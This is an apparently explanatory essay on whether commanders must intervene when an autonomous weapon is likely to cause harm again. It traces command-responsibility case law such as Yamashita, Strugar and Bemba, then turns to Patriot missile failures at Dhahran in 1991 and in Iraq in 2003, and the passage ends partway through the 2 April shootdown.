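# When a commander knows an autonomous weapon is likely to do harm again: the duty to intervene

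## The question and the law behind it

Under the law of armed conflict, a military commander who learns that troops are committing war crimes, or are about to, must try to stop them. Courts and treaty drafters worked out that duty for human soldiers. Armed forces now also have autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Lawyers disagree about what the duty requires when such a weapon has done the killing.

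The question arises when, for example, an armed drone that picks its own targets has killed a group of civilians. Its commander has read the incident report, but nobody has yet found the cause, and the drone is due to fly again in the morning. Does the law require the commander to ground it? If the commander lets it fly and it kills more civilians, has the commander committed a crime? And can the commander stop it at all? That would take authority over the mission, enough time, and perhaps a radio link, which some drones are designed to operate without.

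These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The law of war contains many duties whose breach is not a crime, and it does not require commanders to do what they cannot do.

### Weapons and the people who supervise them

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses a working definition of a weapon that, once activated, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such weapons use target profiles, which describe a type of target by features that a sensor can detect, such as a radar signal or the heat and outline of a tank. Programmers and planners set these profiles beforehand, sometimes long beforehand, based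 on assumptions about the battlefield. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system is software that only proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. Whoever approves a target makes the decision to attack, however little they check it first.

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target and firing at it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the standard version:

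- With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone works this way: its crew, sitting in a ground station, chooses the target and releases the missile.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The American Phalanx gun, which ships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, responds to threats automatically under this kind of supervision.
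- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and fires with no human input after launch. The nearest real example is probably the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar transmitter that matches its profile.

Under Bo and colleagues' definition, both the Phalanx and the Harpy are autonomous, since neither needs a human to act before it fires. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" only for out-of-the-loop weapons and those supervised so little that the human override is mostly nominal, and wrote in 2015 that no such weapon yet existed. The Harpy may already have been a counterexample, depending on how much weight one gives to its narrow choice of targets. Crews can run some systems in more than one mode, so the categories describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. How much human involvement the law should require is a separate,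 unresolved question, which diplomats in Geneva debate largely under the name "meaningful human control".

### The rules on attacks

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, codifies three rules that govern attacks with any weapon. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to do civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

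These rules address the people who attack. A further body of law addresses the people above them.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The leading early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines until he surrendered in September 1945. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" atrocities, and listed 123 of the troops' acts. The first was a plan to massacre the civilians of Batangas province, where, according to the charge, soldiers had mistreated and killed more than 25,000 people. A military commission of five officers heard 286 witnesses, convicted Yamashita on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to hang.

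Yamashita's lawyers argued that the charge described no violation of the law of war, since it did not allege that he had committed or directed any of the acts. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1946, and Chief Justice Stone's opinion held that an army commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power to control the troops". Stone reasoned that unrestrained troops will almost certainly commit violations, and that the law's protection of civilians and prisoners would mostly fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect to protect them with impunity. The Court did not weigh the evidence; it decided only that the charge was proper and that the commission could convict on the facts it had found. The Americans executed Yamashita on 23 February 1946, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

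The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, still includes Justice Murphy's dissent for discussion in its case study, *United States, In re Yamashita*. Murphy objected that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and his control of his army, then condemned him for losing that control. He also objected that they had not tried to prove that Yamashita had ordered or condoned anything, which in his view reduced the offence to "inefficiency". The majority had a partial answer to the first objection, since the commission had considered Yamashita's difficulties with supply, training and communication and still found that he had done less than the circumstances required. It had much less of an answer to the second, and in stating the duty it did not say what a commander must know.

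Later law does say so. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds the same three elements in every modern version of the doctrine:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
2. The accused knew of the crime, or had the degree of constructive knowledge that the particular text requires.
3. The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it.

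The first element depends on effective control, which means the actual ability to prevent or punish the conduct. Judges consider, for example, whether the accused could issue orders and see them obeyed, discipline or remove people, and send units into battle or pull them out. Formal rank matters less. According to the ICRC factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act*, someone with real authority over the perpetrators can be liable without being their official superior, and so can a civilian leader. The ICRC also stresses that this is not strict liability, because the law requires only steps within the superior's power. All three elements assume that a subordinate has committed a crime, called the underlying crime, for which the superior then answers.

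The treaty wording falls into two groups, the older of which is in Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be", if they knew that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" this in the circumstances at the time, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Article 87 obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches by members of the armed forces under their command "and other persons under their control", to suppress breaches where necessary and to report them. A commander who is aware that such people are going to commit a breach, or have committed one, must "initiate such steps as are necessary" to prevent it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary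 or criminal proceedings.

The newer wording is in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Article 28 makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her "effective command and control" if the crimes happened "as a result of" a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances at the time, that the forces were committing the crimes or were about to. The commander must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" in his or her power to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities for investigation. The article is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

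The United States and Israel have ratified neither treaty. The customary rule matters more for them and for civil wars, which Additional Protocol I does not cover. The ICRC's study of customary law states it as Rule 153, in wording close to that of the treaties, and finds that it applies in both international and non-international conflicts.

### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

The United Nations tribunals set up in the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the superior "knew or had reason to know", a shorter phrase than the one in Additional Protocol I. Their judges gave it a fairly settled meaning. The IRMCT, the court that took over the two tribunals' remaining work, has published extracts that trace this meaning from case to case in *Had reason to know standard*.

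The main authority is the Čelebići appeal of 2001, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. The judges held that general information is enough if it would put the superior on notice of possible unlawful acts by subordinates. The information need not identify a particular crime, and the commander need not have read it, so long as it was available. A commander who has heard that some of the soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may already have the required knowledge. Neglecting to acquire knowledge is not an offence in itself under the tribunals' statutes, and a superior who had no warning of any kind is not liable. In the case about the shelling of Dubrovnik in 1991, trial and appeal judges disagreed about how alarming the warning must be.

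"Should have known" sets no such minimum, at least on its face. The test is what the commander ought to have learned in the circumstances, so a commander who set up no reporting system, or made it clear that bad news was unwelcome, can be liable for the resulting ignorance. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges had been wary of this approach. In the 2002 Bagilishema case, they found the trial judges wrong to treat criminal negligence as a separate basis of liability, and advised against describing superior responsibility in terms of negligence at all.

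The two standards differ less than the argument over them might suggest. They lead to different results when nobody warned the commander, but a sufficiently alarming report that has reached headquarters will normally satisfy both.

### Binding rules and punishable crimes

Many violations of the law of war are not war crimes. Bo and colleagues class war crimes as the serious violations of the law of war, and all violations of that law as part of a larger class of wrongful acts for which a state is responsible. Any violation by a state's forces can engage the state's responsibility, and Additional Protocol I makes the state liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", but a violation alone is not enough to punish an individual criminally.

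A violation of the laws of war is usually a war crime only if the person who committed it had a guilty state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians that causes death or serious injury is a grave breach, and so a war crime, when someone commits it "wilfully". For an indiscriminate attack to be a grave breach, the attacker must also know that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Bo and colleagues point out that failing to take precautions is not itself a crime under international law. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness about the effects of an attack can amount to a war crime.

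The Rome Statute's default rule, Article 30, requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic, a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court (2009) took those words to mean virtual certainty. On that reading, it is not enough to foresee that harm is likely and go ahead anyway. The judges noted that the drafters had discussed a paragraph on recklessness throughout the negotiations but deleted it in Rome. They also observed that the "should have known" standard in Article 28 is lower than the standard in Article 30 and is a deliberate exception to it.

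A commander can breach the duty to intervene without being criminally liable as a superior. Suppose an artillery officer shells a clinic because he never checked whether his map was out of date. He has broken the rule on precautions, his state is responsible for the violation, and his army can discipline him. But under Article 30 he has probably not committed a war crime, since he neither meant to hit civilians nor knew that he would. Now suppose his colonel had known for weeks that he skipped his checks. Article 87 covers "breaches", so on its ordinary meaning it required the colonel to step in. But superior responsibility under Article 28 depends on "crimes", and if the officer committed none, the colonel is not liable as his superior, however poor his own conduct. The Bagilishema judges allowed for such cases when they said that some breaches of a superior's duty lead to disciplinary rather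 than criminal liability, and that the line is hard to draw in the abstract.

The remaining limit is what a commander can do in practice, and it helped decide the Bemba case. The pre-trial judges found that Bemba had lacked the intent to commit the crimes himself, so he stood trial as a commander under Article 28, and the trial judges convicted him in 2016. Two years later a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him, holding, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander in one country could do to investigate troops fighting in another.

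## Dubrovnik 1991: when a human commander was on notice

In the autumn of 1991, Pavle Strugar, a general in the Yugoslav People's Army (JNA), commanded the forces blockading the Croatian port of Dubrovnik. Unlike Bemba, he was only a short drive from his troops. His artillery shelled the city's medieval Old Town in October and November. On 6 December it did so again, in an attack that lasted more than ten hours and killed two people.

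The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Pavle Strugar in 2005 of failing to stop the shelling and failing to punish it. In 2008 the appeal judges left the facts almost unchanged, but found that he was on notice seven hours earlier than the trial judges had held, before the first shell was fired. The two sets of judges disagreed about how strong a warning the law requires, not about what he knew.

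### The earlier shelling

According to the trial judgment in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005), JNA guns first hit the Old Town on 23 and 24 October, for about an hour. Residents had thought they were safe there because it was a UNESCO World Heritage site. The army's General Staff had already forbidden attacks on cultural property, and on 24 October Strugar issued an order strictly prohibiting attacks on the city.

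In November his forces attacked along a wide front to take the heights above Dubrovnik, and from 10 to 12 November shells fell on the Old Town again. On 12 November the British journalist Paul Davies and his team filmed between 15 and 17 wire-guided missiles striking. He estimated the day's total at between 30 and 100.

Strugar knew about this. The press had covered it widely, and European Community monitors had written to him to protest. Admiral Miodrag Jokić, who commanded the naval sector around the city and answered to Strugar, investigated the November shelling and concluded that a battalion under Captain Vladimir Kovačević had been in a position to do it. Jokić testified that he asked Strugar, without success, to remove the commander and chief of staff of the battalion's brigade. Nobody was punished.

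### The attack of 6 December

By December Croatian forces held only one height above the city, a hill called Srđ with a Napoleonic fort on top. On 5 December, during ceasefire talks, Strugar ordered its capture and left the planning to Jokić's staff. Strugar understood that his artillery might have to fire on Croatian guns in the wider city to protect the infantry, but he did not remind anyone that the Old Town was off limits.

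ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005) gives an hour-by-hour account, which the presiding judge read out in court. Fewer than 40 soldiers made the assault, with tank support. Kovačević directed it from Žarkovica, a plateau about two kilometres from the Old Town with a clear view of it. Explosions woke residents at about 5:50. Most of the early fire fell on Srđ, but some shells landed in the Old Town almost from the start. At about 8:00 the infantry got so close to the fort that the gunners had to stop shelling the hill, and they turned their full fire on the city. The Croatians had no guns in the Old Town, and the judges found that the JNA crews did not believe there were any. By the time the firing died down, a little after 16:30, it had damaged 52 buildings in the Old Town and destroyed six of them.

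The monitors protested to General Veljko Kadijević, the defence secretary in Belgrade, who telephoned Strugar about the shelling before 7:00. Strugar then rang Jokić and, according to Jokić, told him to stop the attack. The judges did not believe Jokić's account, because the attack went on until the afternoon.

Strugar ordered a ceasefire for 11:15, which Jokić had negotiated with a Croatian minister. The order went to only some artillery units, and nobody told the infantry on Srđ to stop. So the infantry kept attacking, Croatian mortars kept firing to defend the fort, and the JNA guns started firing again. Strugar spent much of the afternoon in Belgrade. Meanwhile, his headquarters sent Dubrovnik a message denying that JNA artillery had shelled the Old Town since the ceasefire.

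The ICTY's trial judges listed what Strugar could have done instead. He could have telephoned Žarkovica for a first-hand report, sent one of his own officers there by road, or sent Jokić, who was closer still. He could also have given the gunners a direct order about the Old Town. The judges added that even if he had ordered a stop to the attack at 7:00, he would still have been liable for failing to make sure that every unit received the order and obeyed it.

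Jokić carried out what the judges called a sham investigation and relieved one officer of his command. That officer had been standing in for one day, and his mortars could not reach the Old Town. Kovačević was promoted eight days after the shelling. The judges acquitted Strugar of ordering the crimes and of aiding them, convicted him as a superior, and sentenced him to eight years. On appeal, two of the five judges doubted that he had known the investigation was a sham.

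### How strong the warning must be

The trial judges found it difficult to decide whether Strugar was on notice before the attack. He knew of "a real and obvious prospect" that his artillery would get out of hand again, and the risk was neither slight nor remote. But he had no information that anyone planned to shell the Old Town, and the assault on Srđ was much smaller than the earlier offensives, which had lasted days and involved ships and aircraft. The judges doubted that further inquiry would have told him more. They thought a cautious commander might well have repeated the ban on shelling the Old Town as a precaution, but that failing to do so was not criminal. In their view he was on notice only from about 7:00, when the call from Belgrade alerted him to a "clear and strong risk" that the shelling had already begun.

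In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2008), the appeal judges held that this was an error of law. The trial judges had required notice of a strong risk, and the law does not. It asks whether the superior had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry" into the risk that subordinates might commit crimes. The appeal judges then applied that test to what Strugar had known before the attack:

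- He had ordered an assault that would involve some shelling of the wider city.
- His troops had shelled the Old Town without authority during both earlier offensives.
- The forces taking part included units involved in November, among them Kovačević's battalion, with the same commander and substantial artillery.
- The existing orders against shelling the Old Town had failed both times.
- Nobody had suffered any consequences for breaking them.

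That was enough to put Strugar on notice. The appeal judges also answered the doubt about what an inquiry could have achieved. Strugar needed only to find out whether his subordinates "properly understood and were inclined to obey" the order to attack Srđ and the existing bans on shelling the Old Town, not to uncover a plot, but he never asked.

They found him on notice from midnight on 6 December. He received no particular information at that hour, but it was the start of the day the charges covered. Almost everything on the list was weeks old, and the new element was his own decision to attack. Moving the time from 7:00 to midnight meant that he had a duty to prevent the bombardment, not just to stop it once it was under way. The prosecutors had named some of the steps he could have taken: issuing a specific order forbidding the shelling, giving less artillery to the units involved in November,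 and either leaving Kovačević out of the attack or having someone watch him.

The trial judges' phrase "substantial likelihood" is part of the test for a different form of guilt, ordering a crime. A commander who orders an attack while aware of a substantial likelihood that crimes will follow can be guilty of ordering those crimes. The prosecutors argued that it made no sense to require more than this before a superior had any duty to take precautions. The appeal judges did not expressly adopt the argument, but their threshold is clearly lower, so a commander who knows too little to be guilty of ordering a crime can still have a duty to prevent it.

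It is harder to say how much lower the threshold is. The written judgment, which is authoritative, still requires the information to be alarming, and it relied on facts specific to these units, this target and these failed orders. ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Pavle Strugar* (2008), which was read out in court, requires only that the superior knew subordinates "could commit crimes". Taken literally, that would put every commander of armed troops on notice permanently. It is safer to read the case as being about a repeated and uncorrected pattern than about risk in general.

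The appeal judges also added two convictions for the damage to the Old Town. They still cut Strugar's sentence to seven and a half years because he was ill, according to SENSE's news report *More Convictions, Milder Sentence for General Strugar*.

### Whether past crimes are a warning of future ones

Strugar's lawyers had objected that liability would be automatic if earlier crimes always counted as notice of later ones. The tribunal had partly accepted this argument three months earlier, in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008). Kubura commanded a Bosnian army brigade whose soldiers plundered the Ovnak area in June 1993. He knew and did not punish them, and in November they plundered the town of Vareš. The trial judges reasoned that, given Ovnak, he must have realised his men were likely to plunder again.

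As the ICTY's judges recounted in the Strugar appeal, the appeal judges in Kubura's case rejected that reasoning because it made notice follow automatically from the earlier crime. They still found him on notice, because the orders he received on 4 November were alarming enough to call for further inquiry. They concluded that a superior's knowledge of past crimes and failure to punish them do not prove that he knew of later ones, but may, depending on the circumstances, be enough of a warning to require inquiry.

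The judges reasoned that soldiers will probably take a failure to punish them as acceptance of what they did, if not encouragement, and so become more likely to do it again. A commander who leaves the first crime unpunished has therefore been warned of the danger and has also increased it. This reasoning depends on the subordinates noticing that nobody punished them, which is one reason it may not fully apply to weapons.

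Kubura's case also shows that a commander on notice is not liable for failing to prevent further crimes if he took the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them. The appeal judges reversed the finding that Kubura had failed to prevent further plunder by his men at Vareš because, according to the ICTY's press release on the judgment, he had taken such measures.

### Whether a warning about one crime covers another

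Milorad Krnojelac ran the KP Dom, a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča where Serb forces held Muslim detainees. He saw a guard beat Ekrem Zeković, a detainee who had tried to escape. In law, a beating becomes torture when the person inflicting it has a prohibited purpose, such as punishment. The trial judges accepted that Krnojelac had seen one such beating, but not that this gave him reason to know of others inflicted for prohibited purposes.

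The ICTY's appeal judges disagreed in 2003. Because he also knew that the detainees were there because they were Muslim, and that guards were mistreating them and often interrogating them, the judges found that a single beating was enough to alert him to the risk of more torture. They convicted him both for failing to prevent the later torture and for failing to investigate the earlier torture.

Under the same judgment, a warning has to indicate the type of crime, though not the particular crime. Information about beatings in general would not have put Krnojelac on notice of torture. He would have needed some indication, however general, that guards were beating people for a prohibited purpose.

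The judges have not said how finely to divide crimes into types. The Dubrovnik case did not raise the question, because the December shelling matched the November shelling in almost every respect, including the battalion commander. A harder case would be a unit that looted houses and then killed the people who lived in them. The Krnojelac judgment suggests that knowing about the looting alone would not put a commander on notice of the killing, though reports that soldiers had threatened the owners might well do so.

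### Whether a commander must go looking

In all these cases the superior had some information to begin with. Under the Čelebići ruling, a superior who had none was not liable merely for neglecting to seek it. The trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in central Bosnia, had held that a commander could be liable if his ignorance resulted from negligence. The appeal judges overruled them in 2004, though they accepted that a superior can be responsible for deliberately refraining from finding out.

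Once alarming information is available, a superior must follow it up. The Čelebići judges held that failing to do so "constitutes knowledge of subordinate offences". A commander can rely on ignorance only if no alarming information was available and the commander had not arranged to be kept uninformed.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires more. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case read its phrase "should have known" as an active duty to find out what one's forces are doing, whether or not any information is available at the time. Courts have done little to test this reading. The trial judges found that Bemba actually knew of the crimes, so his conviction did not depend on it.

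### What the commander must then do

The trial judges in Bemba's case gave examples in 2016 of measures to prevent crimes, which a commander may have to take depending on the circumstances:

- training the troops in the law of war
- obtaining reports that operations complied with the law
- issuing orders to bring unlawful practices into line with it
- disciplining offenders in order to prevent further atrocities
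- issuing orders aimed at the particular crimes, as opposed to routine ones
- protesting against criminal conduct or criticising it
- pressing a higher authority to act immediately
- postponing operations
- suspending, excluding or redeploying violent subordinates
- conducting operations in a way that lowers the risk of particular crimes or removes the opportunity for them

Much of this goes back to the trials after the Second World War, which the ICTY's judges also relied on in Strugar's case. One passage they quoted from the Tokyo tribunal fits Dubrovnik closely. The tribunal said that an army commander does not discharge his duty "by the mere issue of routine orders", but must satisfy himself that they are being carried out. The ICTY's judges also held that the duties to prevent and to punish are separate, so a superior who knows that a crime is coming may not wait and punish it afterwards.

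In late 2002 Bemba sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. When reports of looting, rape and murder reached him, he set up an inquiry, had several soldiers tried for looting, visited the capital and warned his men against misconduct in a speech. The trial judges found these steps grossly inadequate and believed he had taken them mainly to protect his movement's reputation. They said he could have supervised the troops better, removed officers, kept soldiers away from civilians and, above all, brought the troops home. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

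The appeal judges acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The presiding judge, Christine Van den Wyngaert, had been one of Strugar's trial judges. One reason had little to do with command: many of the individual murders, rapes and thefts in the conviction fell outside the charges. The others concerned the measures, and the majority found several faults in the way the trial judges had assessed them:

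- They had paid too little attention to his dependence on the local authorities for any investigation abroad.
- They had ignored his claim that he had written to the country's prime minister about the allegations.
- They had treated his concern for his reputation as evidence that the measures were not genuine, although a commander can have mixed motives and still do enough.
- They had blamed him personally for the shortcomings of inquiries that other people carried out.
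- They had not estimated how many crimes his troops had committed, which made it hard to judge whether his response was in proportion.

The majority also held, more generally, that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh how each would affect his operations and choose the least disruptive, provided that he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must consider the circumstances he faced and avoid hindsight. They must identify what he should have done at the time, not just show that crimes happened and list things he might have done. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, and objected that the majority had abandoned the usual deference to trial judges on questions of fact.

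The ruling helps distant commanders, but it does not make distance a defence in itself. The majority treated distance as a fact that limits what a commander can reasonably do, and a distant commander can usually still recall troops or refuse to send more. The ruling would not have helped Strugar much, because his judges identified concrete steps he could have taken, such as giving an order, making a telephone call or sending an officer by car. He was also free to choose the least disruptive of them. Instead he relied on the existing orders, which he could not reasonably expect to work because they had failed twice in six weeks.

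### The test

For human troops, the cases support the following test of a superior's liability for failing to prevent a crime:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who went on to commit it.
2. The superior knew that the crime was coming, or had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry into the risk of crimes of that type. Earlier crimes by the same troops may be enough, particularly if they went unpunished, but are not enough automatically. Under Article 28, a superior who had no such information because he neglected to seek it may also be liable.
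3. From then on, the superior failed to take measures that were within his power and that he could reasonably expect to work, judged by what he knew at the time.
4. The subordinates committed the crime. At the International Criminal Court, it must also have resulted from the superior's failure to control them properly.

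## The Patriot missile system: known faults and repeated failures

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system that can select and fire at targets by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and, ten days later, an American one, even though commanders had changed how crews used the system after the first shootdown. Twelve years earlier, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile because of a software fault that the Army's engineers already knew about.

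All the dead were American or British service members, so none of these failures led to a war-crimes case. But the commanders in 2003 faced much the same practical problem as Strugar. They had been warned, operations were continuing, and they had to decide what to change.

### How a battery classifies a target

A Patriot's radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives an object's position at one moment. The computer joins successive positions into a track, which gives the object's height, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored criteria and classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters and so threatens the battery itself.

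The battery also sends the object an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. The computer treats a missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile. A friendly jet with a failed transponder can therefore meet the criteria for a missile if it also flies like one.

The crew's next step depends on the system's mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is on the loop and the Patriot is operating as an autonomous weapon system. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

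Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement once it starts. The Army adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely, and when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of the engagement.

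### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by U.S. congressional auditors, explains how the system could lose track of a Scud. The computer used the Scud's speed and the time of its last radar echo to predict where it would be next. It then processed only the echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. If the Scud was outside the gate, the system lost it.

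The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To use the count, the computer had to convert it into seconds, which in effect means multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the digits short. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, and the error kept growing until someone restarted the system. After 100 hours it came to:

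3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's figures also imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, so an error of a third of a second put the gate nearly 700 metres out of place.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

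After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half and the system could no longer track a Scud. The designers had not expected this to matter because they built the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in each place.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack:

- **11 February:** The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.
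- **16 February:** The office released corrected software.
- **21 February:** The office told Patriot users that very long run times could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way.
- **25 February:** The Scud hit the barracks. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The engineers could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the data they had, since a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours means 50 per cent in 20. They did not, because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. For the same reason, their message did not define "very long". Restarting the system reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds.

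The people with the alarming information were in Alabama, and the people who could have restarted the battery had at most a vague warning. An officer who read the message could have asked how long was too long, but had little reason to think the question urgent. The Israelis used portable recorders, but U.S. commanders chose not to attach them for fear of shutting the system down, so the Americans had no comparable data of their own. The commanders' choice was defensible, but it made the Americans depend on someone else to notice the fault.

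A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it would not have guaranteed an interception. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that the Army's main documents did not support its claim that the Patriot succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds.

### Warnings before 2003

The Army came out of the 1991 war confident in automatic mode, although Hawley had heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. By the time of the next war, several groups of people knew that Patriots could misidentify their own side:

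- Army testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training.
- Exercises had repeatedly shown that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, worked poorly. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.
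- Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on how people fail to supervise automated air defences. An Army investigator told him years later that it had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.
- Pilots disliked flying near Patriots, whose radars often locked on to them. Lieutenant Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot, named avoiding them as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, which UPI (2003) reported after his death.

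It is less clear how much of this had reached the senior commanders in the Gulf. They could at least have asked, since the test results and exercise records belonged to their own armed forces.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

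The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory causes that the RAF's board of inquiry found. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that did not show in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

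The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board thought the criteria should have concentrated on those Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they were trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

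An American investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but thought those rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado. According to the British account, the crew decided to launch, relying on a wrong classification that they had little means of checking in the time available.

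### The F-16 and the order to stand by

After the Tornado was shot down, the coalition command had evidence that the danger was real. PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003) reported the same day that a British spokesman at Central Command's headquarters in Qatar had promised rapid steps "to ensure that there is no repetition".

Within two days, an American F-16 pilot found that a ground radar was tracking his aircraft, mistook it for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but injured nobody. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) dates this to 24 March, and Ding to 25 March. According to StrategyPage, the weaker source, the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, and the battery did not shoot back because its software apparently recognised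 the F-16 as friendly. Ding quotes a pilot who said afterwards that the Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and now had one radar fewer.

The F-16 incident showed that the danger ran both ways, because pilots who feared Patriots might attack them. It was a further warning that Patriot crews and friendly pilots identified each other poorly, though it revealed nothing new about what might cause a Patriot to fire on a friendly aircraft.

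At some point after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. The compromise seemed sensible because the radars kept scanning for ballistic missiles, the crews could still respond at short notice, and commanders didn't need to know the exact cause of the first loss to give the order.

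### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

On 2 April Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

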